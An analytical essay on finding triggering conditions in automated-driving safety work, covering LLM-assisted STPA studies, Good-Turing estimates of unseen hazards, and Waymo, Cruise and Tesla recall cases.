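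Results for STPA are also mixed. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in unaided analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Siddique, another team found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, applied ChatGPT to emergency braking and to managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT may be too unreliable without human intervention but could outperform experts with careful design. Several of these studies used models that are now well behind the best, so their error rates should not be taken as those of current models.

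Instructions and software can prevent some errors. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests meant to provoke faults such as invented citations, missing types of unsafe control action and overconfidence. Adding 21 specific rules for STPA raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

Their tool also creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or give a reason for leaving it empty. This guarantees completeness only relative to the control diagram, which the model also draws, because the software cannot create a slot for a command that the model left out. With four slots per command, a list of 183 unsafe control actions requires a diagram with about 46 commands, whereas a list of 45 could come from a diagram with as few as 12.

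It is harder to establish whether models find conditions that experts missed. If a model's list is scored against an expert's, a correct addition gets no credit and may count as an error. Hodge and colleagues avoid this by simulating each proposed scenario and counting it as a triggering condition only if the simulated system violates a safety constraint during the run, regardless of who proposed it. Their simulator represents the scene as symbols on a coordinate grid rather than as realistic images, so it could not confirm that a person in a dinosaur suit would cause camera-based perception to fail.

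Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI-drafted list spend most of their effort checking what it contains, look less for what is missing, and doubt hazards that it omits. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70 per cent of their effort, but this figure was not measured in safety teams. The best evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. As a simple precaution, engineers can finish their own list before they see the AI's. This also keeps the two lists independent, which matters for estimating what both have missed.

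### Estimating what is still missing

The overlap between two independent lists gives a rough estimate of the total. In the comparison of STPA and FMEA, FMEA found 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, or half. If it found half of all hazards, and its own list amounts to 19 once the finer entries are merged, the total is

*N* ≈ 22 × 19 / 11 = 38

Together, the two analysts found 30 hazards, so about 8 remain. The estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that finding one with the first method doesn't make it more likely to be found with the second. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because some hazards are obvious and others are hard for anyone to notice. For example, neither analyst listed any human errors. These differences increase the overlap between the two lists and make the estimate too low.

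With a record of events from test drives, developers can use the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a fleet has recorded *n* triggering events and sorted them into kinds, such as "low sun behind a pedestrian". If *N*₁ kinds have occurred exactly once, then

*P*(next event is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

If 200 events include 30 kinds seen only once, the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15 per cent. The estimate comes from treating each of the 200 events in turn as the next one. An event would be new compared with the other 199 only if its kind occurred once, which is true of 30 of the 200.

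In general, if kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that the next event after *n* events is of a new kind averages Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The average of *N*₁/*n* is Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same, so *N*₁/*n* can estimate that chance without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

The estimate has a standard error of roughly √(*N*₁ + 2*N*₂)/*n*, where *N*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If *N*₂ is 15, this is √60/200, or 3.9 percentage points, so the chance of a new kind could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 23 per cent. That chance is a share of events rather than of kinds, and the missing kinds are mostly rare, so the fleet may have seen far fewer than 85 per cent of the kinds that exist.

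The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The events are independent. One snowstorm can produce twenty events of the same kind, which makes the record look more repetitive, and so more complete, than it is.
- The next event comes from the same conditions as the record. A new city, another season or a retrained detector breaks this.
- The kinds are fixed. If engineers split "glare" into low sun, headlights and wet road, they may turn one common kind into three rare ones and raise the estimate.
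- Somebody notices every event. A miss that the labellers also overlook never enters the record.

The formula does not work on an analyst's list. A guideword table lists each condition once, so *N*₁ equals *n* and the estimate is 100 per cent however thorough the table is. Slice discovery and falsification produce repeated failures, but they select their inputs, so the result would reflect the search method rather than conditions on the road.

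### Rare conditions and the heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail when conditions that are each very rare together make up a substantial share of events. Road conditions may well be distributed this way. Low sun recurs every clear morning, but a fleet may encounter a horse on a motorway or a mattress in the lane only once in its lifetime.

Two imaginary cases show the difficulty. In one, there are 106 kinds of triggering event, all equally common. In the other, there is no limit to the number of kinds, and the *k*th most common has a probability proportional to 1/*k*^1.5, so the hundredth is a thousand times rarer than the first. After 200 events, both would typically contain about 30 kinds seen once, and the Good-Turing estimate would be about 15 per cent in each. Further driving has very different effects:

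| Events recorded | Chance that the next is new, equally common kinds | Chance that the next is new, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 16% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 13% |
| 2,000 | Practically zero | 7.5% |
| 20,000 | Practically zero | 3.5% |
| 200,000 | Practically zero | 1.6% |

If all kinds of event are equally common, doubling the number of recorded events finds nearly all the kinds. With the heavy-tailed distribution, it takes a thousand times as many events to cut the chance that the next event is a new kind to a tenth of its current value. The estimate of this chance is sound in both cases, but it doesn't show how fast the chance will fall as more events are recorded. Developers could tell the two cases apart by looking at the common kinds, since a single kind would account for over a third of events in the heavy-tailed case. They would still have to guess how the tail continues beyond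 the rarest kinds they have seen.

Heavy tails also make the assumptions harder to meet. Rare conditions often come in clusters, as costumes do at carnival, so a fleet that stays in the depot that week records none of them. The estimate is also coarse, since with 200 events its smallest value above zero is 0.5 per cent. It would be zero if no kind of event had occurred exactly once, although an unseen condition could still be common enough to matter across millions of cars.

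ISO 21448 requires an argument that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low. Betschinske and colleagues describe a final step after testing, in which developers review the results of all the SOTIF activities and set out the argument on which a release recommendation is based. The Good-Turing estimate can help quantify the risk for this argument. Suppose the 200 events came from 2 million kilometres of driving, one every 10,000 kilometres. If an estimated 15 per cent of further events were of a new kind, one of these would occur about every 67,000 kilometres. If one in a hundred of these led to a collision, unidentified conditions would cause a collision about once every 6.7 million kilometres. Developers could compare this rate with their acceptance criterion.

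The weak point is the assumed collision rate of one in a hundred. Developers can measure how often known kinds of event lead to a collision, but not kinds they have not seen. Unknown kinds may be more dangerous than known ones because nobody has designed a response to them. A cautious developer would therefore assume a higher collision rate for new kinds, use the upper end of the estimate's range, and define what counts as a separate kind before counting.

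Koopman and Widen describe the standard's approach as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. With a heavy tail, this is still possible because the remaining events may be rare enough to accept, but extra test driving is a slow way to achieve this. A broad safeguard, such as slowing down for any solid object that the lidar cannot identify, can reduce the risk from many rare conditions without anyone having to list them.

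## Conditions that were found only after release

Recalls and official investigations show some of the triggering conditions that still caused problems on public roads. In the United States, a manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and provide a remedy, which for driving software is usually an update. The best-documented cases involve two robotaxi companies, Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise, and Tesla, whose driver assistance requires human supervision.

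The recall filings do not state whether the software at fault was learned or hand-written, so classifying a case either way means inferring from a few sentences of description.

### Errors in prediction and planning

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of the company's cars stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on too early. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could determine that the waiting car was in the bus's way and move the car on.

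The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed an update so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The priority feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so engineers who tested only the new prediction method might have had no reason to examine that feature.

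Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Coglianese (2026) in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In November 2026 the agency began to review whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*).

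Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district complained of violations after a letter of 5 November 2025 in which Waymo said that updates were in place. In one of them, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed was still in the road. Installation only began on 5 November, so some cars in the early violations may still have had the old software. The old software cannot explain the incidents after 17 November, which may involve a second triggering condition.

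In another Waymo case, on 20 April 2026, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain through weather restrictions and map changes. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

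The car detected the water, so the fault was probably in the planned response. A sensor limit may have contributed, because cameras and lidar detect the surface of floodwater but give little indication of its depth. Engineers would then have needed a rule for water of unknown depth, and slowing down without stopping was a poor one.

On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible coupling, pulled out in front of a Cruise car. The bus's rear section then hid its front section from the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and assumed that the rear would follow. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days later.

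Uber's software in Tempe discarded past positions too readily, while Cruise's relied too long on something its sensors could no longer detect. Cruise fixed the problem within two days, which suggests that the fault was in a rule engineers could edit, although they may instead have added a rule to correct a learned predictor.

A simulation that gives the planner a perfect list of objects would probably have missed this condition. Such a list includes the front section even when a real sensor cannot see it, so the prediction would have been correct. To reveal the condition, the simulator has to model what each object hides from the sensors.

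Waymo had a related problem with police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a case in which a car followed an officer's directions, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car then had a collision. Waymo completed an update on 6 November 2026. In both cases, the software received relevant information and then could no longer detect its source. Tests on single images cannot reproduce this sequence.

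### Poles, chains and closed lanes

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do.
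- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo updated the software and maps for 672 vehicles. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and asks how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Part of the answer may be the number of conditions, since five well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values for four yes-or-no conditions without including one in which all four hold.

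A low score for a pole could come from a neural network, a hand-written formula or a wrong label. In each case, engineers could have found part of the danger by reading the planner's rules. If the rules allowed the planner to drive into an object with a low score, the engineers could have asked which permanent objects might receive one and whether the map would keep the vehicle away from all of them.

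Waymo's cars also hit chains and gates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions seven such collisions cited by NHTSA and nine more that Waymo reported. All sixteen happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused injuries. The report attributes them to how the software detected the object or responded to it, but does not specify whether perception or planning was at fault. Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles after an update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

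Waymo says it had already identified chains and gates internally as an area for improvement, and was working on updates, when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024. Waymo does not say whether it identified them before the first collision. The search for triggering conditions may have worked in this case, and the failure may have been the decision to keep driving until a fix was ready.

Driving into closed freeway lanes has proved harder to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and 13 events. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In June 2026 it installed software meant to correct both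 problems and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy in late November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

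"Construction zone" was an obvious entry for a pre-release list, and the June remedy targeted it. The later incidents suggest the entry was too broad. Developers would have to find out which arrangements of cones, signs and traffic still led cars into closed lanes.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone and includes a system that should detect when their view has degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this system may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

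Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, and its analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2025 Tesla said that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced this processing or which vehicles had it. The agency moved the case to a more detailed stage that month, and estimates that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). When it sent Tesla further questions in July, it had not concluded that there was a defect or ordered a recall.

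Questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) overlap with the methods used before release. The request asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which a sensor-physics analysis can help to estimate. It also asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the datasets for two versions of the warning system, and at what threshold each version acts. The question about training data implies that the warning system is learned.

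The condition therefore seems to involve both a sensor limit and a learned monitor that can miss it. Any engineer would have listed glare and fog, but it is harder to know whether the monitor recognises them early enough for a driver to react. Developers can find out only by testing the monitor on images of increasing severity. A monitor that uses the same cameras as the detector it checks may also fail in the same scenes.

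### Which method could have named the condition

Every entry in this table is an inference from the filings. No company or regulator assigned the cases to these categories or methods.

| Case | Probable source | Method that could have named it | What the analysts would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden front of a bus | Hand-written logic | Guideword "part of", applied to a tracked object | The software predicted the front section's movement even when it was hidden |
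| School bus, original defect | Hand-written logic | STPA, for a stop that ends too soon | The feature for priority vehicles could override the stop |
| Flooded lane | Hand-written logic, perhaps with a sensor limit | STPA, for too little braking | How the planner responded to water of unknown depth |
| Utility pole | Undetermined | Analysis of planning logic | A low damage score and a missing map edge removed both protections |
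| Chains and gates | Undetermined | Sensor physics, for thin objects | The chain's thickness, the beam's width and the number of points the detector needed |
| Closed freeway lanes | Undetermined | Search for failing groups of images, plus a review of priorities | Labelled recordings of many kinds of closure |
| Glare, fog and dust | Sensor limit and learned perception | Sensor physics, then tests of the monitor | The visibility at which the detector fails and at which the monitor reacts |

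Falsification could also have found the school-bus defect without anyone knowing about the priority feature. It would have needed the requirement that a car never pass a school bus with its stop arm out, and a simulation that ran the new prediction software. Software updates to cars already in service introduced both this defect and Cruise's bus defect, so a search completed before the first release would have found neither.

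Matching a method to a condition is easy once the crash has happened. A guideword list with hundreds of entries will contain something close to almost any accident, but Cruise would not have known from "object partly hidden" to test an articulated bus that brakes just after its front disappears from view. A fairer test would be to give analysts the old design documents without the crash report and see whether they rank the condition high enough for someone to test it.

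### What the filings leave out

Public filings show the conditions found after release but not how many the same developers found and fixed beforehand, so they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. If seven conditions were missed, the public record would look the same whether the developers had caught seven others, half of the total, or 693, which is 99 per cent. Published accounts of methods, such as BMW's safety framework, do not supply the missing number unless they also report what the methods found. If developers published a dated list of conditions and test results before release, outsiders could check which later recalls involved conditions already on the list.

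The filings are also an uneven sample of the conditions missed before release. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the first school-bus investigation, and a car that passes a bus in front of witnesses is easier to report than one that brakes late on an empty road. Waymo owns its fleet and identified the first school-bus event through its own monitoring. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform analysis of crashes, so NHTSA believes that some may be missing from the count. Waymo's larger number of filings is therefore poor evidence that its cars have more triggering conditions than Tesla's.

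Repeated events can also make a record seem to contain more information than it does. Of the 13 events in Waymo's first freeway recall, 12 happened on two days. Estimates of undiscovered conditions assume that events are independent, but these events were related because cars with the same software met the same kind of closure and made similar errors.

Companies describe causes briefly. NHTSA's form has a separate field for the cause, but Waymo left it blank or marked it "not reported" in its filings on the pole, the chains and gates, the school buses, the flooding and the first freeway recall, so what is known about the causes comes from the defect descriptions. A company can describe a conflict between two priorities in a sentence, but it may not know why a network misread a row of cones, so errors in learned perception are probably harder to identify from filings than errors in rules.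 All three undetermined cases in the table may involve perception, so the table cannot show which kind of software fails more often.

### Crash rates and the developers' case

Waymo presents its recalls as a normal part of its safety process. The school-bus chronology partly supports this, since Waymo found the first event on 22 September 2025 without a citation or complaint and finished installing an update eight weeks later. The incidents after that update are evidence that the process is not sufficient.

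The company's stronger argument is its claim, reported by Rivers, that Waymo cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the comparison is sound, it matters more to public safety than the number of recalls, because ISO 21448 allows triggering conditions to remain if the risk is acceptably low. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on its recall.

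A low average crash rate can hide a serious triggering condition. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have five. If one of the five came from a single triggering condition, fixing it would prevent a fifth of the remaining serious crashes, but Waymo's cars would go only from having 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers to having 96 per cent fewer. None of the school-bus violations covered by the 2025 recall or the closed-lane incidents ended in a collision, so they did not add to the crash count. Developers therefore need to count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, even when the student had already reached the pavement or the construction crew was working further down the road.
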